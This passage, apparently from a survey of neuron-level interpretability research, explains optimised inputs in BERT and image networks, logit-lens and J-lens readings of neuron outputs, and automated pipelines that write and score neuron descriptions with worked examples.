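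The comparison was also between one free vector and one word. The word had no context, only a marker on each side, whereas a unit deep in BERT may respond to phrases or whole sentences. A single vector can carry far more information than a single word. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a single input vector for each text until a frozen language model could reproduce the text from it. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 numbers like BERT's, reproduced 80 tokens of ordinary text and 65 tokens of randomly chosen words.

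BERT wasn't among the models they tested, and reproducing a text is different from exciting a unit. But the result suggests that it would be fairer to compare the optimised vector with the best passage in a large corpus, or with the best text that a token search can construct. The best passage might reach far more than 3%. Thompson and colleagues compared constructed texts with corpus passages in Pythia-12B, but Baeumel and colleagues tried neither kind of text in BERT, and they list longer inputs as future work.

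The average may also hide large differences between units. The standard deviation of the best word's activation was 1.9, larger than the average of 1.28, so some units must have responded to a word much more strongly than the average suggests. If a unit reaches 10 on one word and responds very little to the others, that word might explain it well.

Finally, Baeumel and colleagues maximised individual coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which aren't neurons in the sense used for the rest of this subject. Each coordinate mixes contributions from all 3,072 hidden neurons in that layer and lacks the hidden neurons' privileged basis. Many hidden neurons could therefore correspond to words even if no output coordinate does.

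Baeumel and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network rather than revealing what it normally responds to. They had some early success with penalties that pulled the vectors towards real embeddings. Their results show that one shouldn't explain a unit by naming the word nearest to its optimised vector. But they didn't test word-based descriptions on text, which would be necessary to support the broader conclusion that words can't explain single units.

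### How many units does a word take?

Baeumel and colleagues then asked whether groups of units encode words. They chose 100 target words, 80 at random and 20 by hand to include common ones. For each word, they ran it through BERT and selected the k units it activated most, either in absolute terms or relative to the highest activation that any word in the vocabulary produced in that unit. They then optimised an input to maximise the group's average activation and checked whether it landed near the target word. The relative ranking gave these results:

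| Units in the group | Cosine with the target word | Target word was the nearest word | Activation: optimised vector | Activation: target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0% | 8.94 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 48% | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.207 | 67% | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| 450 | 0.266 | 65% | 1.16 | 0.69 |

With the absolute ranking, the target was the nearest word in 36% of cases with 250 units and 53% with 450. When it was the nearest, the other nearby words were often related to it. For "crowd", they were "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 units.

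This result is a useful check on the method because it shows that gradient ascent on a free vector can reach a word. It is much weaker evidence about how BERT stores words, because Baeumel and colleagues selected each group of neurons by its response to the target word, which they acknowledge may seem circular.

In a toy network of 9,216 units, each unit takes the dot product of the input with its own random vector, so no unit or group encodes anything. The vectors of the 250 units that respond most to "crowd" have an average cosine of only about 0.08 with "crowd". Each has a small positive component along "crowd" and is otherwise random. The input that maximises the 250 units' average activation lies along the sum of their vectors. In that sum, the random parts largely cancel and the components along "crowd" add up, giving a cosine of about 0.8 with "crowd". So recovering the word doesn't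 require the group to encode it. A large enough group of measurements will identify the input they came from, much as Bäuerle and Wexler found that a whole layer's activations were an easier target than one neuron's.

In the table, the optimised vector's advantage shrinks from a factor of 8.3 for 10 units to 1.7 for 450, because it is harder to excite 450 units at once than 10. The target word's own activation also falls, so the smaller advantage doesn't show that words suit larger groups better.

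In the failed cases, the nearest words were often random or only symbols. Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that those groups didn't encode their target words. If one accepts this explanation, no failure could count against the method. One could test the conjecture by changing a group's activations in BERT and checking whether BERT's predictions about the target word change more than its predictions about other words.

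### What happened with images

Researchers who study image networks have debated the value of optimised inputs for longer than those who study language models, and they have more data. Optimised images first appealed to them because the images might separate the features that cause a unit to respond from those that only appear alongside them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) explains that dog eyes usually appear on dog faces, so it is hard to tell from photographs alone which of the two a unit responds to. If only the eyes matter, an image optimised to activate the unit need not include a face.

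Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much optimised images help people predict what activates a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants looked at images that strongly and weakly activated a unit, then said which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% of the time after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster with photographs.

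Both new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the task easy. Using photographs as questions may also have favoured photographs as explanations. But explanations of a unit are usually meant to predict its behaviour on natural inputs, so photographs are the right test. The optimised images were informative, though less so than real examples.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an optimised image can have nothing to do with a unit's ordinary behaviour. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that occur during optimisation. A unit at the end of the circuit responds to feathers if the input is a photograph and to doughnuts otherwise. Optimising an image for this unit therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit ignores doughnuts in photographs.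 Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

No one had tampered with BERT, so it matters more whether something similar happens in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues took units in the last layer of Inception V1, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat". For each earlier layer, they compared the activations from a cat photograph with those from an image optimised to excite the cat unit. They scaled the similarity so that two cat photographs typically score 1 and photographs of different classes typically score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0, so they excited the cat unit without exciting most of the units in those layers that cat photographs excite.

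Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's extremes guarantees little about its response to other inputs. Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If they guess the midpoint for any other input, they will be wrong by at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who also knows that the function is a neural network, because for any unit there is another with the same two extremes whose responses to other inputs differ enough to break the guarantee. This is a worst-case result, and real neurons may be much more predictable. But it means that any confidence in an optimised input has to come from evidence about the particular network.

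Real examples can be manipulated too. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents a way of altering a network that changes both a unit's optimised images and its top-activating photographs. If nobody has manipulated the network, though, the photographs at least show some of what the unit responds to in natural input.

### Staying close to natural inputs

Later work has tried to fix the problem by restricting the optimiser. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real image instead of noise and maximises

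activation − λ × (distance between the hidden activations of the new image and those of the original)

With a moderate λ, the resulting images had hidden activations closer to those of natural images in the same class than the natural images' activations were to one another. They therefore pass the check that ordinary optimised images fail. In a harder version of the photograph test, participants scored 58.4% with these images, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The standard errors were about five percentage points, so the advantage over photographs is small and uncertain, although the paper reports a statistically significant improvement.

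Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose drawing many images from a modified distribution instead of looking for one maximum. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is the activation it produces, their distribution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β favours stronger activations. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

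The formula also applies to text, and it gives a precise reason to distrust vectors that match no word. Such a vector has zero probability in ordinary use, so the formula excludes it however strongly it activates the unit. An odd but possible text has a small positive probability, so it can be included if its activation is high enough. The fluency penalty in token search has nearly the same effect. For a text t of n tokens, maximising f(t) − λH(t) amounts to maximising p(t) exp(β f(t)) with β = n/λ, where p(t) is the probability that the language model assigns to the text. Token search looks for the single text that scores highest under this formula, whereas Zhou and colleagues would sample many, which should give a more varied picture of what activates the unit.

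### What an optimised vector is good for

Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised inputs for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives an example of such exploration with images. When the researchers optimised an image without restrictions for a direction meant to represent a concept, they often got fine-grained noise like that in adversarial examples. When they added restrictions that favoured natural-looking images, the results showed exaggerated features of the concept and agreed with real examples they had collected separately.

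In a language model, an optimised vector gives a rough upper bound on the activation that a token search can reach. If the search reaches 9 and the best vector found reaches 10, searching longer will probably gain little. A large gap is much less informative, because it may consist entirely of activation that no text can produce. The bound is only rough because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. For a fair comparison, the vector and the text should occupy the same number of positions.

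One could also use the vector to narrow a token search, by ranking the whole vocabulary by similarity to it, running the model on the top few hundred tokens and keeping any that activate the unit. The nearest word was rarely the best one in BERT, so most of these candidates will fail, and for a single position it is simpler to test every token. The approach is more useful for longer inputs, especially if the optimisation starts from the embeddings of a real passage and penalises moving away from them, as in *Feature Accentuation*. A large change at one position would then suggest that the word there is worth replacing.

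Continuous prompts and the detoxification method both feed a model free vectors that match no token exactly, so how its neurons respond to such vectors is part of its ordinary behaviour in these applications. Someone investigating why a continuous prompt works, or whether a small shift in the embeddings could get past a safeguard, would want to know which vectors excite a neuron, whether or not they correspond to words.

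Before using an optimised vector to explain how a neuron responds to text, researchers can run a check designed by Geirhos and colleagues. It compares the activations in all the earlier layers for the vector, for passages that strongly activate the neuron, and for unrelated passages. If the vector resembles the activating passages no more than the unrelated ones do, it activates the neuron through different processing in those layers and shouldn't inform the description. Baeumel and colleagues published their optimised inputs, so anyone could run this check on their BERT units without repeating the optimisation.

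## Reading what a neuron adds to the model's output

The searches described so far look for inputs that make a neuron fire, but they don't show how its firing affects the model's prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" to the model's output for two unrelated facts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Bible. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

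### From an output vector to a list of tokens

A neuron with activation a and output vector v adds a v to the residual stream. Later layers add their own vectors, but a v is still part of the sum from which the model computes the logits. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token t is

a (wₜ · v), where wₜ is the unembedding vector of token t

Neither vector depends on the input, so a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. A positive activation raises the logits of tokens at the top of the ranking and lowers those of tokens at the bottom. A negative activation does the opposite.

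Take a made-up model with a two-dimensional stream, three tokens that would be equally likely without the neuron, and v = (−1, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Dot product with v | Probability at a = 0.5 | Probability at a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | (2, 0) | −2 | 19% | 51% |
| "Mary" | (1, 1) | 0 | 51% | 19% |
| "boat" | (0, −1) | −1 | 31% | 31% |

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the positive pole makes "Mary" more likely by lowering the logits of the other two tokens, even though the logit of "Mary" doesn't change. The logit of "boat" falls by half a point at one pole and rises by half a point at the other, but its probability is the same at both. The probabilities of tokens in the middle of the ranking barely change, so researchers read the two ends.

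*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) calls this method VocabProj. It passes v through the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, and gives the top and bottom 50 tokens to a language model to describe. In Llama 3.1 8B, the multiplication takes about half a billion operations per neuron, far fewer than the model needs to process one token of text.

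The ranking doesn't show which pole the model uses more. Gerstner and Schütze's "again" neuron, for example, usually subtracts its output vector, which makes "again" less likely.

### Why early layers are hard to read

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a vector from inside the model. It works best in the model's last layers, where few layers remain to transform what a neuron has added. An early neuron's addition passes through many more layers, and its main effect may be to switch other neurons on or off. For instance, a neuron that marks a passage as Dutch could help later neurons raise the probability of Dutch words, even if its own output vector resembles none of those words' unembedding vectors.

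Attention can also carry a neuron's effect to later positions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the logit of the actual next token in 100 web documents. In layer 0, the top contributor had fired at a position before the predicting one more than half of the time. This was less common in later layers. A ranking based on v alone assumes that the neuron acts only at the position where it fires, which the paper calls locality bias.

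### The J-lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that takes later layers into account. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to the stream at one layer changes the stream at the end of the model, both at the same position and at later ones. For a single prompt and a pair of positions, these effects form a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages the matrices:

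J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts. Each layer has its own J. To read a neuron's output vector, one ranks the vocabulary by wₜ · (J v) instead of wₜ · v. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged.

In the three-token example, suppose later layers on average swap the stream's two coordinates. J then turns (−1, 1) into (1, −1), and the dot products become 2 for "John", 0 for "Mary" and 1 for "boat". The positive pole therefore promotes "John", so the logit lens had the poles reversed.

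Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a vector generally makes the model likely to say with how the model uses it in that particular context. But averaging also cancels opposite effects. If a neuron strongly raises the score of "boat" in half of its contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect on "boat" is zero.

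They tested the lens by intervening on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they prompted the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens just before the answer. They then removed the stream's component along the lens vector for "Soccer" and added an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions that affect the model's output.

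The lens may miss some of what a neuron adds to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues approximated the stream with combinations of typically no more than 25 lens vectors, which accounted for at most 10% of its variance. The readouts were also noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Each lens vector corresponds to a single token, so concepts that need several tokens are harder to find.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging slopes can work. If activations followed a normal distribution, the average slope would equal the slope of the best linear prediction, even if the model were nonlinear. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the lens's average slope differs from that of the best linear prediction.

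Some of the noise comes from the averaging itself. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also changes how gradients are computed and tokens are filtered. With all these changes, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

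The J-lens doesn't always beat the logit lens, a simpler method. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, found that the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are much older and smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't overturn the original findings, but it is a reason to compare the two methods before using the J-lens on a new model. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found the logit lens quite useful, though less reliable in early layers.

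### One output for unrelated inputs

Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to neurons' output vectors to revisit three reasons researchers had moved away from studying neurons: a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread across many neurons. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

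The "John" neuron, number 2760 in layer 28, illustrates the first issue. It adds "John" when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. The neuron is gated, and its activation is always negative when the gate is open, so it subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. The vector itself lowers "John", so subtracting it raises "John". Someone who read only the tokens the vector raises would miss the name, which the input description also omits.

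A neuron like this is polysemantic by the usual definition, since password tools and Gospels have little in common. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the evidence for polysemantic firing, because the two findings concern different parts of the neuron. Its input vectors determine where it fires, and many unrelated texts can produce a large activation. Each activation then scales the same output vector, which may stand for a single concept. In their companion article, Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

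Cammarata's Titanic neuron may be a similar case, since many of its seemingly unrelated triggers came just before "boat". Tigges and colleagues also argue that inputs that look unrelated may have the same role in the model's computation, although they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds at one moment, so a neuron could still add one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole. Reading tokens can also hide differences in meaning. A vector that raises "bank" looks like a single concept whether the model is using it for rivers, money or both, and the same applies to "John". The figure also depends on someone's judgment of which concepts are unrelated.

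Moving a neuron's output to another layer tests whether the layers use the same coordinates. If a vector written in layer 10 has nearly the same effect when a researcher adds it in layer 20, the layers in between must respond to it in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Reading a neuron could require the J-lens, which is designed to correct for changes between layers, even if the neuron's meaning is stable across most of the model. The middle layers could share one set of coordinates, which the last few layers convert into the form that the unembedding requires. Gurnee and colleagues saw something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the readout in the final few layers switched from concepts the model was representing to the predicted next token.

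On the third issue, Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Arora and colleagues give an example in their work on state capitals. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it first retrieves the state and then its capital, using groups of neurons for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Reading one neuron's output reveals one piece of this process. A neuron may also have contributed to an answer even if the model still answers correctly after a researcher switches that neuron off.

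### Descriptions written from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions based on a neuron's outputs are as good as those based on its inputs. They studied 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 9,600 sparse autoencoder latents from three models. Besides VocabProj, they used TokenChange, which sets the neuron's activation to a high value on 32 random passages and records which tokens' logits change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange runs the whole model, so its results include effects that pass through later layers.

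They gave each description two tests. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the neuron more on average. In the output test, they generated text while holding the neuron at a high activation, then did the same with two randomly chosen neurons. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

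| Source of the neuron's description | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6% |
| Top-activating examples, best of several descriptions | 89.8% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% |

An unrelated description should pass the input test about half the time, so the output-based descriptions contained information about what activates a neuron. This makes sense if neurons often promote words related to the ones they respond to. But the output-based descriptions were clearly worse than descriptions based on examples.

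The order reversed on the output test, where output-based descriptions generally did better. Scores for neurons and latents in MLP layers reached only 45–50%, compared with about 66% for latents in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes its effects harder to detect in generated text. VocabProj again did worst in early layers.

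Descriptions that combined top-activating examples, VocabProj and TokenChange generally scored higher on both tests than descriptions from any one method. The exception was the best-of-several method, which scored highest on the input test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied why the sources complement each other by comparing descriptions of 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B whose input-based and output-based descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relationship for 13%. For 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one. For the other 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one latent fired on text about business and competition, and its output promoted the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding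 war", which neither would have revealed alone.

A latent's outputs can also suggest inputs that might activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its dataset had activated them. They built prompts from the tokens that each latent promoted or suppressed, and had a language model write sentences from the latent's output-based descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9.1% of the MLP latents. In most successful cases, a start marker followed by a single token was enough. Comparing these results with those from random vocabulary tokens would show how much the output readings had helped.

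### What the output leaves out

The output vector doesn't show when the neuron fires. The description "adds 'John'" accounts for both facts that Shone and Dunlap describe, but it doesn't predict whether the neuron also fires for John Lennon. Experiments that hold a neuron at a high activation have a related problem, because they force it on in text where it would normally be inactive. A neuron that promotes "war" after "trade" might have a different effect in the middle of a recipe.

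Tokens can also describe only some of a neuron's effects. A neuron that tracks position in a list may be very important to the model without promoting any particular word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that even when the J-lens correctly identifies a concept, it doesn't explain how the model computed it.

A neuron's effects through later layers depend on the text, so neither a logit-lens ranking nor an average over a thousand prompts can capture them fully. Arora and colleagues calculate these effects separately for each prompt by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of a token's logit with respect to that activation. If the activation is −3 and the gradient is −0.5, the neuron contributes about 1.5 to that logit. A language model then writes a description from these contributions across many prompts. The contributions are approximate because the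 gradient can change as the activation does. Researchers can check an important case by setting the neuron's activation to zero and rerunning the model on the same text. The change in the logits includes every later layer's response to losing that neuron, although other neurons may make up for part of the loss.

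## Writing a description and testing it

A description summarizes in a sentence the passages that activate a neuron and the tokens it promotes. People can write these descriptions, but slowly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) reports that an expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take more than 27 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions and usually have other language models test them.

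### Explainer, simulator, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) built the pipeline that most later work is based on. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model.

1. An explainer model reads passages that strongly activate the neuron. Each token comes with its activation, rescaled to a number from 0 to 10. The explainer writes a short description.
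2. A simulator model reads the description and some text, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

The simulator's prediction is the average of the numbers it might give, weighted by their probabilities. If it assigns a probability of 70% to 0, 20% to 5 and 10% to 10, the prediction is 2.

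The pipeline scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and the average score across all neurons was 0.151. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons weren't very interesting. Descriptions written by humans were better than GPT-4's.

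A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the simulator couldn't apply a correct description. The last of these happened with the judging model that couldn't recognise palindromes even when given the right label.

### A score worked out by hand

Suppose a made-up neuron fires on doctors and on boats, but the explainer noticed only the doctors. On one short text, the simulator makes these predictions:

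| | The | old | doctor | 's | boat | sank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between real activations aᵢ and predictions pᵢ is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are the averages, here 2.33 and 1.67. The top of the fraction comes to 56.7, and the two sums under the root to 67.3 and 83.3, so

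r = 56.7 / √(67.3 × 83.3) ≈ 0.76

This correlation is close to the 0.8 that so few neurons in GPT-2 XL reached, although the description misses one of the neuron's two triggers. Precision is 1, but recall is only 1/2, because the description predicts one of the two real firings. The correlation is still high because the prediction is right about the strongest firing and about all four tokens on which the neuron is silent. If the description were "doctors or boats" and the simulator predicted 10 for both, the correlation would rise to 0.985 and the recall to 1.

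Correlation also ignores scale. If the simulator had predicted 1 for "doctor" instead of 10, the score would still be 0.76. Scale matters when someone puts the predicted activations back into the model, but not when comparing two descriptions of a neuron.

### Separate poles and trained explainers

Choi and colleagues adapted the pipeline to the gated neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by collecting separate passages for each neuron's positive and negative poles. The two poles are often related. For example, one neuron's strongest positive activations occurred on text that included "east coast" and the "eastern" Sierra, while its strongest negative activations occurred in passages about the Pacific Northwest. An explainer that received both sets together might have produced only "places in America".

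They also stopped giving the explainer a number for every token and instead put brackets around the strongly activating tokens. This made the text easier to read and raised the scores.

The most effective change was to write many candidate descriptions and keep the one with the highest simulation score. For the positive pole of neuron 8883 in layer 31, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best was a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The neuron was apparently responding to spelling, so words such as "stable" would have misled a reader who looked for a shared topic.

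Writing more candidate descriptions brings diminishing returns, so Choi and colleagues trained a better explainer. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each pole of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The untrained model would have needed about 150 candidates to match the trained model's results with 50. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the candidates less varied.

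They also fine-tuned a simulator from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. Describing every neuron in the model, with 25 candidate descriptions per pole, cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

For comparison, a human expert described 100 neurons and could use the simulation score to improve each description. On text that neither the expert nor the automatic method had used, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55.

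These scores depend heavily on the simulator. With a larger Llama model that had no special training as the simulator, the same descriptions averaged 0.38 and 0.34. The fourfold rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that descriptions became four times as good, particularly as the model being explained and the text also changed. The trained simulator had learned from automatic descriptions, so it may find information in them that a person wouldn't, a risk Choi and colleagues acknowledge. But the automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher with the untrained simulator, so the training probably doesn't explain all of their advantage.

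The descriptions mainly cover the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and noted that people who want to steer a model need to know where a neuron doesn't fire. The description that left out "John" for the neuron Shone and Dunlap studied also came from this database, and was written from inputs alone. Another widely used pipeline, from the research group EleutherAI, also gives its explainer a list of the tokens that a latent promotes.

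An explainer also needs enough context. Arora and colleagues used gradients to trace the activations of 128 neurons in each layer of the same Llama model back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. A display that shows a few words around each highlighted token can therefore leave out the cause of the activation and lead the explainer to describe the token instead.

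### Several descriptions for one neuron

The neuron that responds to doctors and boats needs either two descriptions or one that joins the two triggers with "or". An explainer is likely to miss the second trigger if it is rare. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 small whose main behaviour outnumbered another of its behaviours by almost 50 to 1.

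Foote's solution is to sort a larger number of examples automatically before anyone reads them. For an ungated neuron with input vector k, and a copy x of the residual stream at the firing token, the program multiplies the two vectors entry by entry:

e = (k₁x₁, k₂x₂, …)

The sum of these entries is the dot product k · x, so e records which parts of the input contributed to the activation. The program then groups examples whose vectors e point in similar directions. These groups were tighter and further apart than groups based on x alone, which also contains information the neuron ignores. A gated neuron has two input vectors, so the method would need some changes.

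*NeuronScope* groups descriptions rather than examples:

1. GPT-4o reads strongly activating passages and writes long explanations that include every plausible pattern.
2. It splits these into sentences that each state a single condition.
3. A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings, and the program keeps the most central sentence from each group.
4. GPT-4o revises each of these in up to five rounds. It sees the earlier versions with their simulation scores and writes eight new ones per round, of which the program keeps the best.

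The paper tests this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, in four layers each. The revisions raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 layers. In one layer of Gemma, for example, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The method found about five groups per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the others.

The gain from revision may come partly from selection. Five rounds of eight candidates give the program 40 chances to find a description that happens to suit the validation text, and the paper's definition of the score also uses a validation set. When Choi and colleagues scored their best-of-25 descriptions on new text instead of validation text, the average score dropped by 0.04.

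The number of groups is also hard to interpret. In the paper's example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama got six descriptions, all about programming code. Three of them concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, so someone else might count two or three behaviours. Splitting a description into parts also doesn't guarantee that the parts cover everything the neuron does. One of the raw explanations was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions covers them. The paper studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more varied triggers than most.

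The descriptions in a set should be tested together. The simulator can make a prediction from each description and take the highest at every token, which is how "doctors" and "boats" together scored 0.985. Each description would get a mediocre score if tested alone on the same text, even though it was correct.

### Agents that run experiments

An explainer that only reads passages can't test how the neuron would respond to a different word. Bills and colleagues went further by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation, running them through the model being studied, and having GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. The revised explanations scored higher.

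An agent can repeat this process and choose its own experiments. If substitutions show that "nurse" and "plumber" work as well as "doctor", it can then check whether the job has to be the subject of the sentence. MAIA, an earlier agent for image models, similarly made new images to test its guesses. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write their descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The agent uses its experiments to write the description, so they can't also serve as the final test. If the agent keeps revising the description until it fits every sentence tried, that fit doesn't show whether the description holds for other sentences.

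### What each test can miss

Simulation is only one way to test a description. In detection, a judge model is given the description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron fires anywhere in the passage. This takes much less compute than predicting a number for every token. Another test has a model generate new text from the description, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test. The most demanding test replaces the neuron's real activations with simulated ones while the model is running, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

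These tests catch different mistakes. Suppose one description of the neuron for doctors and boats is too narrow, "doctors", and another is too broad, "anything to do with work or travel".

| Test | "Doctors" | "Anything to do with work or travel" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top-activating and random passages | Caught if boats appear among the top passages | Often missed |
| Detection against random text | Caught if the firing passages include boats | Mostly missed |
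| Detection against near misses | Caught if the firing passages include boats | Caught |
| New text written from the description | Missed | Caught if the text goes beyond doctors and boats |
| Replacement by simulated activations | Caught if the model needs the neuron for boats | Caught if the false activations disturb the model |

Detection also doesn't check whether the description identifies the right token, because the judge considers the passage as a whole. Neuronpedia lists a variant called fuzzing that tries to address this. The judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens should activate the unit. The highlighted tokens are the ones on which the unit fired in passages that activate it, and random tokens in passages that don't, so a judge can still do well by recognising the topic. Highlighting the wrong tokens in activating passages would make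 the test harder.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran the replacement test on an entire MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the layer but uses only 32 of its 32,768 latents at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent, and Llama 3 8B predicted the activations from these descriptions. When the predicted activations were used for every latent, Pythia's predictions were about as bad as when the layer's output was set to zero.

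The main reason was that the simulator marked too many inactive latents as active. Only about 32 latents should be active at a given token. Even if the simulator were right about 99% of the inactive ones, it would wrongly mark about 330 as active. Its actual accuracy on them was roughly 80%, which means about 6,500 mistakes per token. Paulo and Belrose reduced these mistakes by rescaling the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be, but this also removed many correct activations.

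A description can therefore score well in a test of one unit and still be far too imprecise to replace that unit in the model. The result doesn't show that the descriptions contained no information, since detection scores did predict which of them were more precise. The simulator was also small by current standards and worked from single sentences, so better descriptions and simulators might do much better.

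### How well the newest descriptions do

Tigges and colleagues report the strongest results so far for individual neurons. Their judge model distinguished passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, and it wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than a corpus of 10 billion tokens did. It also simulated strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron.

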